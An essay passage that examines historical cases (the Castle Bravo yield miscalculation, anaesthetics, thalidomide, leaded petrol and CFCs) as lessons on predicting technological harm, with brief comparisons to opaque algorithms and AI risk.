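The extra yield has proved much harder to explain, although for decades nearly everyone thought they knew the reason. Bravo's fuel contained lithium and deuterium. Lithium comes in two stable forms, lithium-6 and the much commoner lithium-7, which has one more neutron. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen even heavier than deuterium. Tritium then fuses readily with deuterium:

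⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

²H + ³H → ⁴He + n

Here *n* is a neutron, ²H is deuterium and ³H is tritium. The neutron from the fusion reaction carries about 14 MeV of energy and can make more tritium.

On the standard account, the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast enough neutron can break it up too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction absorbs energy, so neutrons below about 3 MeV cannot cause it and can produce tritium only from lithium-6. At 14 MeV, however, lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce tritium. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. Lithium-7, which the designers had dismissed, would then have been excellent fuel. Wellerstein gives this explanation, and it also appears in popular histories of the hydrogen bomb and in Los Alamos's internal documents.

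Bates and Chadwick (2024), who both work at Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They don't dispute that the designers knew little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the reaction's cross-section for 14 MeV neutrons at 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), counting only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July Los Alamos had raised the estimate to 325 ± 75 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. Bates and Chadwick also say that physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew about the lithium-7 nucleus.

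But they report that when Los Alamos recalculated Bravo with modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to the yield. Since this contradicted what their own laboratory had long believed, they asked Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, to check the result. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

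Bates and Chadwick speculate that the original calculations went wrong elsewhere, perhaps in the equations of state, which give the pressure of a material at a particular density and temperature. Few surviving documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy at the time, and Bates and Chadwick conclude that the real reason "may never be fully understood".

This is good evidence against the lithium explanation, but outsiders cannot check it. The paper does not give the calculated yield with and without lithium-7, and refers to a separate Los Alamos report for the calculations. A programming error at one laboratory would probably not turn up at the other, but both could have started from the same wrong assumption about the device. Lithium-7 was probably not the main cause of the extra yield, and nobody has established what was. The explanation was easy to believe because, within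 months of the test, physicists discovered that they had underestimated by a factor of six a reaction that would make a bomb stronger, and they had little reason to look for another cause.

### What is left of the lesson

Bravo appeals to people who distrust confident calculations, and Ord and his colleagues used it as their example of a flawed model. In the lithium story, someone simply left out a reaction, which makes Bravo a very neat example. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, the flaw could have been in the materials data or a crude approximation, and we can't confidently say what kind of mistake it was.

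The general warning still holds, because some of the world's best weapons physicists, who had every reason to get the number right, predicted about 6 megatons and got 15. The false explanation, if it was false, makes the warning a little stronger. People who think they have found the mistake in their last calculation will trust the next one more, and in this case the physicists may have corrected something that was barely wrong.

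Bravo is weaker evidence about the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because the two calculations were of different kinds. The 1946 report made a bounding argument, whereas the figure of 6 megatons was a best estimate, which nobody meant as a limit. Bravo's designers had also supplied a limit, and the yield came right up to it. That is uncomfortably close, but the limit was far more useful than the estimate. Bostrom says in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that humanity has not been especially careful or wise about technology and has "just been lucky" not to invent something that destroys it, but the fact that physicists were right about the atmosphere and wrong about Bravo doesn't by itself show that the world was lucky in which one they got wrong.

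The fallout forecast is more worrying for anyone who relies on bounding arguments, because the planners had deliberately erred on the side of caution and still declared inhabited islands safe.

### How rough is "roughly"?

Even with an error of two and a half times, it is fair to say that engineers can roughly calculate a weapon's power in advance, because the reach of blast damage grows much more slowly than the yield. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, and the cube root of 2.5 is about 1.36. A 15-megaton bomb therefore does the same damage about 36 per cent further away than a 6-megaton one. That difference could kill the crew of an aircraft flying at what they thought was a safe distance, but it would matter little to somebody deciding whether such a weapon could destroy a city.

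Predictions for other early tests varied in accuracy. Mike's designers expected 10 megatons and got 10.4, although they had thought 50 was possible but unlikely. Five weeks after Bravo, a Livermore device called Koon yielded only 0.11 megatons, which the National Security Archive calls a fizzle. The result convinced the scientists that another device they had planned to test would not work either, so they cancelled that test.

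The science of thermonuclear weapons was also immature in 1954. The Mike test had taken place only sixteen months earlier, and Bravo used a new fuel. Even the simpler fission bomb had given physicists trouble. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that the American programme went two years without realising that a uranium bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart too soon, until the British pointed it out. Weapons designers learned a good deal from test explosions, including 67 in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958.

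The bad prediction in 1954 shows that the present understanding of nuclear weapons came partly from tests that went wrong, and that it may not apply to a new kind of design. It does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they write about what engineers can do now. It also does not contradict their statement about the fissile material needed for a chain reaction, since Bravo went wrong after the chain reaction had started.

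They could also have made a stronger point about nuclear weapons. A bomb, like a charged battery, can release only so much energy, and physicists can calculate that limit even if the designer badly misjudges the yield. It is hard to think of a similar limit on the harm that an AI system could do if it were smarter than people and made its own plans. This difference would remain even if every yield prediction were off by a factor of two or three, and it has more to do with the other items on their list than with the accuracy of the calculations.

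The comparison could wrongly suggest that someone who knows how powerful a weapon is also knows what it will do to people. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times the yield of Bravo. The National Security Archive notes that it produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. At Bikini, the rule for protecting people already required planners to allow for about 15 megatons, so a perfect prediction of the yield might have made no difference for Rongelap.

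## Anaesthetics and thalidomide: drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The designers of Castle Bravo had a detailed theory of their bomb and still got its yield wrong. Doctors are often in the opposite position, because they know what a drug will do for most patients but not why. This was true of both general anaesthetics and thalidomide. Hospitals still use anaesthetics every day, but thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children.

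### Anaesthetics since 1846

In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave a man ether to breathe while a surgeon cut a growth from his neck. The man said afterwards that he had been aware of the operation but had felt no pain. This was obviously better than ordinary surgery, even without a trial, though nobody could explain how ether worked. According to *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review, more than 300 million patients a year now have a general anaesthetic.

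Anaesthetists can predict the dose very well. They measure a gas's strength by the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move at the surgeon's first cut. Patients differ so little that about 1.3 times this concentration keeps roughly 95 per cent of them still. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton noticed that the gases that dissolve best in oil are also the strongest. Multiplying the concentration needed by the oil-to-gas ratio (how much more concentrated the gas becomes in oil than in the air above it) gives nearly the same number for each gas.

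| Gas | Concentration that keeps half of patients still (atmospheres) | Oil-to-gas ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0115 | 91 | 1.0 |
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 224 | 1.7 |

The concentrations differ by a factor of nearly 140, but the products differ by a factor of less than two. Meyer and Overton concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty parts of nerve cells. The rule predicted the strength of new gases well, but the explanation was at best incomplete, since chemists later found compounds that dissolve well in oil without causing anaesthesia.

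Researchers then turned to the proteins in nerve cells, and more recently to circuits in the brain. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) reports that it is still unclear which of the many molecular targets matter most. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) calls for more research on how patients lose consciousness, which seems to be a separate process from waking up. Researchers agree more about how anaesthetics affect the brain as a whole. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (2026) describes two leading theories of consciousness that both attribute anaesthesia to a breakdown in how distant parts of the brain combine information. This explanation does not fit every drug equally well, because ketamine leaves the brain much more active than propofol does.

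Anaesthesia has become very safe for people. *A Retrospective Study on Canine and Feline Mortality during Anaesthesia* cites human death rates for comparison with those of pets. In one study of 217,365 general anaesthetics, the anaesthetic alone caused death in 0.002 per cent of cases, or one in 50,000. In another, of 785,467 patients, it did so in one in 200,000. Each rate is imprecise because it rests on only about four deaths, and neither includes deaths to which the anaesthetic merely contributed. Reported rates for dogs range from 0.009 to 1.29 per cent. Vets use many of the same drugs, so much of the safety in human medicine probably comes from the care given with them.

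Doctors acquired this record partly through deaths. In 1848 Hannah Greener, who was fifteen, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail, and doctors argued for decades about why such patients died. Later they studied their failures more systematically. *Adult perioperative cardiac arrest* describes a 1993 Australian analysis of 87 cardiac arrests around the time of surgery. The staff who reported them thought 58 per cent were preventable. Doctors could learn from such cases without a theory of unconsciousness, and many of the recommendations that resulted from the analysis are now minimum standards.

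Surgery as a whole has improved less clearly. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* (2024) combines 35 studies and finds that deaths during or soon after emergency operations fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 since then. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292 per 10,000, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures include people who died of their injuries or illness, so they are a poor measure of the anaesthetic's safety.

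### How a trial replaces an explanation

Most drugs have less obvious effects than ether, so doctors need a controlled trial to detect them. Researchers divide patients at random into two groups, give the drug to one group and not the other, and compare the results. Random division makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody has thought of. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the difference.

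Suppose 70 of 100 patients sleep well on a new sedative and 50 of 100 do on a dummy pill. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance might move it, is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points. The true effect therefore probably lies between 7 and 33 points. The calculation involves no biology, which is why a trial can replace an understanding of the drug.

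But the estimate is an average for people like those in the trial, taking the drug in the same way, and it covers only the outcomes that somebody recorded. A trial can also miss rare harms. If *n* patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no injuries when the risk is *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no such injuries is therefore still consistent with a risk of about one in a thousand.

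### Thalidomide outside its tested range

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative safer than barbiturates, which can kill in overdose. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* records that it spread to more than 40 countries. Many women took it for morning sickness, and babies were soon born with missing or shortened arms and legs and damaged eyes, ears and hearts. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (2018) notes that early reports of these births met with denials that the drug was responsible. Two doctors independently identified the cause in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* counts over 10,000 reported cases from more than 46 countries.

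Thalidomide helped people sleep. Grünenthal's tests did not meet the standard of a modern trial, but a good trial of a sedative would probably have missed the harm too. It would have recruited adults with insomnia and recorded how they slept, whereas the worst injuries were to unborn children.

*New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* (2025) reports that nobody had observed birth defects in mice or rats before thalidomide went on sale. This is weak reassurance unless somebody had looked properly in pregnant animals. Even then it could have been misleading, because thalidomide deforms the limbs of rabbits and humans but not those of rodents, according to *Cereblon-Based Small-Molecule Compounds to Control Neural Stem Cell Proliferation in Regenerative Medicine*. Timing also matters, because different organs are vulnerable in different weeks of pregnancy.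 In an American trial published in 1961, pregnant women took thalidomide for insomnia, but in the last three months, long after the limbs have formed.

### Would an explanation have helped?

Whether understanding thalidomide would have helped the company predict birth defects depends on which of the drug's effects it understood. An explanation of how thalidomide makes people sleepy might not have covered its effects on embryos. To predict the birth defects, a chemist would have had to know what the drug does to a developing limb, and biologists in 1957 didn't know enough to work that out.

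Researchers took decades to work out how thalidomide acts. *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes two earlier theories, that the drug caused chemical damage known as oxidative stress and that it stopped new blood vessels from growing. Neither theory identified the molecule the drug acts on. In 2010 a Japanese group led by Hiroshi Handa found that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction.

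The explanation was still incomplete in 2015, when the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* said that thalidomide presumably prevents cereblon from marking proteins for destruction. Later work suggested that the drug instead makes cereblon mark the wrong proteins. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* identifies one of them, and people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can be born with arm defects similar to those caused by thalidomide.

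A partial explanation could even have made things worse. Thalidomide comes in two forms that are mirror images of each other, and in 1979 researchers reported that only one causes birth defects. A company with this finding in 1957 might have sold the other form as safe. But the body turns each form into the other, so babies would still have been injured.

Testing in early pregnancy would have worked much better. William McBride, one of the two doctors who raised the alarm in 1961, reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with about 1.5 per cent normally. At those rates, 50 women taking the drug would have had about ten affected babies instead of about one. Because such a trial would have injured children, testing should have begun with pregnant animals of several species, including rabbits. Norman Gregg, an Australian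 eye doctor, had already given reason to do this in 1941, when he showed that rubella in early pregnancy can damage a baby's eyes.

The company needed to know enough about pregnancy to see what its tests had left out, even if it didn't know how thalidomide worked. Doctors now prescribe the drug again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The agency could approve the drug twelve years before researchers identified cereblon, the protein it binds to, because these controls only require knowing when the drug is dangerous. They do not work everywhere, and in some developing countries women treated for leprosy have continued to give birth to affected babies.

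### The American law of 1962

The United States had mostly escaped. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for more evidence of safety, at first because of reports of nerve damage in adults. Later she also asked about safety in pregnancy. The manufacturer had nevertheless given samples to more than a thousand American doctors, and some babies were affected.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, as well as safe. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. Before, they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. The law also required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

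The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kelsey had blocked it using the safety rules of a 1938 law. The 1962 law made trials the normal proof that a drug works and did not require an explanation of how it works. The reaction to thalidomide also led the FDA in 1977 to advise companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, advice it kept until 1993. This protected embryos from experimental drugs but left doctors knowing less about how approved drugs affect women.

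### The case for accepting opaque algorithms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to defend opaque algorithms. Some doctors and ethicists want medical AI to explain its diagnoses, as an engineer can explain the design of a bridge. London replies that the engineer can do this because she knows nearly all the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer, and they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieved pain.

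London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer more often than the comparison group. He concludes that rejecting a more accurate algorithm simply because nobody can explain it is a "lethal prejudice". He would approve algorithms the way regulators approve drugs, for a stated use, after trials against ordinary care, and with checks afterwards.

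One of London's examples shows how hard it is to specify what an algorithm should be used for. An algorithm trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The records did show this, but only because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home might have killed some asthmatic patients. London rightly says the fault would lie in using the algorithm for a task that nobody had tested, but researchers realised the danger because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a rule they could read. Without it, they might not have known what to test. Some of London's critics argue that a less accurate system may help patients more if doctors can interpret it, because its benefits depend on how they use it.

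Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general account of when to trust such a system. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow how. They give four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
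- tests of whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that opening up the algorithm would not settle whether to trust it, because this usually means building a second algorithm to describe the first, and people would then need a reason to trust the second. This is a fair warning, but the second algorithm need not be perfect to be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a recent article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with an AI system more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Similarly, a simplified model of a gas still explains the pressure in a tyre. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent, since they say that their account does not require transparency but later call transparency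 necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

They do not think a doctor can decide what to do from a reliable result alone. An algorithm might correctly identify a premature baby as at risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor would give antibiotics at once, while another would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both would be putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of this but still see reasons for fear, one of which is the gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

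Thalidomide suggests a different difficulty, which is that a technology is only ever reliable at a particular task, for a particular group of people. In 1960 a doctor could have pointed to several years of success and plenty of expert approval, and she would have been right to trust the drug as a sedative. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

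### Debts that come due later

In his 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain accepts that refusing a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works would be pedantic. He worries about what happens as a society accumulates answers without explanations. He calls this a debt, which the society may clear by finding the explanations later. He dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995, almost a century after the drug's discovery, although John Vane had found the main part of it by 1971.

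Not knowing how drugs work does the most harm when the drugs interact. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, and nobody can run a trial of each. If patients take three or more drugs together, the number of combinations grows even faster. In practice, Zittrain says, people discover bad interactions after the drugs are on the market.

The hay fever drug terfenadine is a good example of why it helps to understand how a drug works. It was safe for most people, but some who took it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole developed a dangerous heart rhythm. Ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Once pharmacologists understood this, they could look for other drugs that block the same enzyme instead of testing every pair. They could not have identified those drugs from trials of terfenadine alone.

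Zittrain expects the same problem with machine learning, as one system's answers become another's data. His example has a simpler cause. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used formulas to price a book about fly genetics. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $1.7 million before anyone stepped in. Both formulas were easy to understand, so explaining each part of a system separately does not always explain how the parts interact.

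The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002) writes in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* that every technique has an "epistemic base", the knowledge of nature it depends on. When the base is narrowest, people know only that the technique works. A narrow base makes a technique hard to improve or adapt to new circumstances. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, Mokyr adds that inventions with a narrow base are likely to have unexpected consequences.

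This is plausible, and thalidomide fits it well. But Mokyr does not compare inventions that people understood with ones they did not, and one of his main examples fits the claim badly. Fritz Haber knew a good deal of the chemistry behind making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser then unexpectedly ran off fields and fed huge growths of algae, which left parts of the coastal sea without enough oxygen for fish. The inventors could not have foreseen this without knowing a lot about coastal ecology, however well they understood their own process. Mokyr is still fairly optimistic, because people have usually corrected such mistakes, but he admits that the companies responsible have little reason to pay for the correction unless regulators or courts make them.

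### When a track record is enough

A track record can replace understanding when conditions stay the same, failures are visible and people can withdraw the product. Anaesthesia nearly meets all three requirements. A specialist watches each patient, sees most problems within minutes and can turn off the gas. With thalidomide, doctors changed the conditions by giving it to pregnant women, and the harm to their babies became visible only at birth, months later. A track record is even less adequate for an opaque language model if its makers keep changing it and its users keep finding new uses for it.

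Whether doctors notice a drug's harm depends partly on luck. They traced the limb defects to thalidomide because such defects are normally so rare. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* also mentions reports of more miscarriages at the time. If the drug had caused only miscarriages, doctors might have taken much longer to suspect it.

Even with anaesthetics, some failures are hard to see. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that a patient who neither responds during an operation nor remembers it afterwards may still have been conscious. A British audit in 2014 found about one spontaneous report of awareness for every 19,000 general anaesthetics, while studies that question every patient afterwards find one or two cases in a thousand. Neither method can detect an experience that the patient has forgotten.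 Research also conflicts on whether anaesthetics harm or protect developing brains, and a small effect on a child's learning would not be visible in the operating theatre.

Withdrawing thalidomide stopped most new cases within a year, but it did nothing for the children the drug had already injured. People who needed a sedative could take something else. The world cannot give up ammonia fertiliser in the same way, because by Mokyr's figures, about 40 per cent of the protein supplied by the world's crops around 2000 could be traced to it.

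## Leaded petrol and CFCs: one harm foreseen, the other not

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to develop two products that the world eventually gave up. In the early 1920s he and his colleagues found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol let car engines run more efficiently. In 1928 he turned to refrigerators, and his group developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that did not burn and were hardly poisonous. Lead from car exhausts harmed people all over the world, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

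Midgley intended neither harm. Scientists warned about the lead before leaded petrol was first sold, but more than forty years passed before anyone connected CFCs with ozone loss.

### What people knew about lead in the 1920s

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air before a spark lights them, and it wastes less fuel if it compresses them more. Too much compression makes the mixture explode instead of burning steadily, which causes a knocking sound and can damage the engine. Adding about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented this.

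Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, quote the letters that officials and companies exchanged about leaded petrol. In October 1922, four months before it went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that it was a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised the matter with the DuPont chemical company, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the question, under a contract that eventually let the makers veto publication.

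Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Another 35 of the 49 who worked there fell severely ill, many with tremors and hallucinations. Midgley told reporters that men at another plant had ignored warnings about getting the fluid on their skin. He washed his hands in the fluid to show how safe it was, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

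These men had handled the concentrated liquid, which drivers never touched. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925 to consider the danger to everyone else. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated how much lead people would breathe in the street. He had found about one part carbon monoxide per 10,000 in New York street air, and calculated that leaded exhaust would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. Someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in a ten-hour day would therefore take in roughly half a milligram of lead. By one published estimate, a milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning. Henderson admitted that the dose would be smaller if some of the lead stuck in the exhaust pipe.

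Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year, and he wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. His colleague Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning, asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?" She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even inside a supervised factory.

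The makers replied that nobody had shown any harm from ordinary use. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further. He thought it would be a blunder to give it up out of fear alone. Robert Kehoe, the makers' medical consultant, promised that they would stop selling it at once if anyone demonstrated an actual hazard. Health officers in Ohio had looked for illness among filling station workers and found none. Henderson did not think this proved much, because ordinary doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

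In his own experiment, Kehoe had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but both groups turned out to contain about the same amount of lead. Dust from returned cans of the concentrated additive had drifted through the room where he kept the animals. Kehoe said this had spoiled the experiment and could not happen with diluted petrol. Henderson thought the contamination fairly illustrated what happens when people leave lead lying about.

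Ethyl had already suspended sales, and the conference asked for an expert committee. The committee examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and within seven months it reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and urged the government to keep studying the risk. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government never did. Ethyl and scientists in its pay carried out the later studies, and sales resumed in 1926.

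By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), records that 117 countries still used it in 2002 and that the last sales for cars ended in Algeria in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. UNEP cites studies suggesting that leaded petrol lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points, and it estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year. Nobody can count these deaths individually, because lead contributes to heart disease and strokes, which have many other causes. The figure is therefore calculated and could be quite inaccurate.

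The critics of 1925 foresaw only part of this harm. They worried mainly about recognisable lead poisoning, especially in people who worked in traffic, and said little about children's intelligence. But they were right that lead would build up in people's bodies and that doctors would be slow to notice the damage, so it is fair to call the harm anticipated.

### Does it matter that nobody wanted it?

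The doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes the two bomber pilots, goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. On the usual modern version, people may cause a harm that they foresee if four conditions hold:

- What they do is not wrong in itself.
- They aim at the good effect and not at the harm.
- The harm is not the means by which they achieve the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

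Writing about war, the political philosopher Michael Walzer added that they must try to reduce the harm, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

Leaded petrol meets the first two conditions easily. Selling motor fuel is not wrong in itself, and nobody at General Motors wanted to poison anyone. The third condition is harder to judge. Lead left deposits that fouled the engine, so the makers added a bromine compound to carry it out through the exhaust. They therefore intended to put lead into the air as a means of keeping engines clean. They could say they did not need anyone to breathe it, but philosophers disagree about how finely one may divide an intention. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber could claim to need the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war was over. The makers have a better case than the bomber. The engines would have run just as well if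 the wind had blown all the lead out to sea, so it is hard to call the poisoning a means to anything.

Leaded petrol fails the fourth condition. Howard and his colleagues defended it as essential to saving the world's oil, but a benefit counts only so far as people could not have got it more safely. Kettering, the president of Ethyl, told the same conference that engines could run at high compression without knocking on fuels containing alcohols or aromatics such as benzene. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, the industry's executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative. The alternatives did take up far more room in the tank than a few drops of lead, and benzene is also poisonous. So lead's real benefit was being cheaper and more convenient, which is a weak reason for exposing a whole population to a poison that builds up in the body.

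A defender could answer that the makers did not know how large the harm would be, and that an expert committee had cleared them. That defence is reasonable for 1926 but gets weaker each year afterwards, because the committee had asked for independent studies and the makers took over the research themselves. The makers also fail Walzer's extra condition, since they did little to find out how much harm there was to reduce.

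The first three conditions, which concern the act and the intention behind it, hardly affect this verdict. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly objected to double effect because she thought it odd to tell a pilot that he must examine his own intentions to learn whether he may drop his bombs. A health official judging leaded petrol in 1925 needed to know how much lead people would breathe, what it would do to them, and what else would stop an engine knocking, but not what General Motors wanted.

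### "Unintended" as an excuse

Parvin and Pollock, who wrote the conversation about smart cities, describe what they call the "angel trick". An angel who only carries out God's orders can admit that other problems exist and say that they belong to somebody else's department. This apparent modesty removes the person's responsibility for harms they can plainly see. Kehoe came close to it when he told the conference that for some months the hazards had been in the hands of medical men, not the industries. He was one of those medical men, and the industry employed him. Parvin and Pollock also observe that developers readily take credit when unintended consequences are good.

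Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, makes a related argument in *The Ethics of Invention* (2016). She argues that calling a consequence unintended suggests that nobody could have thought about it beforehand, or needed to. She also objects that the term refers only to intentions at the time of design, although people keep making decisions about a technology for as long as they use it. Leaded petrol supports her argument. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Midgley's intentions in 1922 had little relevance to a company that was still selling the additive after this evidence appeared.

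In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of historical case studies published in 2001, the European Environment Agency concludes that regulators often ignored warnings, including "loud and late" ones, but also that some costly consequences could not have been foreseen. CFCs are probably the best example of unforeseeable harm, at least for their first forty years.

### Why a harmless gas destroyed ozone

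Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1930 Midgley showed a meeting of chemists that the new gas was much safer by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. This demonstration was honest, unlike the one in which he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead. It showed that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable, the properties that mattered for use in home refrigerators.

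The commonest refrigerant, CFC-12, has molecules made of one carbon atom, two chlorine atoms and two fluorine atoms (CF₂Cl₂). They hardly react with anything at ground level, and this is what let them do damage higher up:

1. Reactive molecules in the lower air break down most gases that contain hydrogen, but CFC-12 contains none. It barely dissolves in rain either, so it survives for decades and slowly mixes upwards into the stratosphere.
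2. Above much of the ozone layer, it meets ultraviolet light strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets one of the free oxygen atoms that ultraviolet light produces at that height: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Steps 3 and 4 together turn ozone and a free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the process. It eventually becomes part of a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, but by a common estimate a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. A less stable gas would mostly have broken down near the ground and done little harm to the ozone.

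Chemists in 1930 knew that the ozone layer existed, but they did not know that traces of chlorine could destroy it. They also could not have detected CFCs at the tiny concentrations that later built up. Andrews notes that by 1971 scientists were finding the gases everywhere in the air, and that in 1972 nineteen companies set up a panel to study what happened to them. Even in 1973, James Lovelock, who made the first measurements over the Atlantic, wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

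Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where such a stable gas would end up. He and Mario Molina worked out the answer and published it in *Nature* in June 1974. They soon estimated that if production continued at the current rate, 7 to 13 per cent of the world's ozone would eventually be lost. Someone could have asked Rowland's question decades earlier, since a gas that nothing destroys has to go somewhere, but nobody in the 1930s could have worked out the answer. From 1974 onwards, people anticipated the harm, so the makers could still doubt the prediction but could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

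### The hole that the models missed

For the next decade the forecasts went up and down as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 16 per cent in 1979, but at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. In the models, most of this loss occurred around 40 kilometres up and decades in the future.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that a third of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was already disappearing each spring. Brought down to the ground, all the ozone overhead in October would once have made a layer about three millimetres thick, but by the early 1980s it would have made one of about two. NASA's satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and the staff were still checking them.

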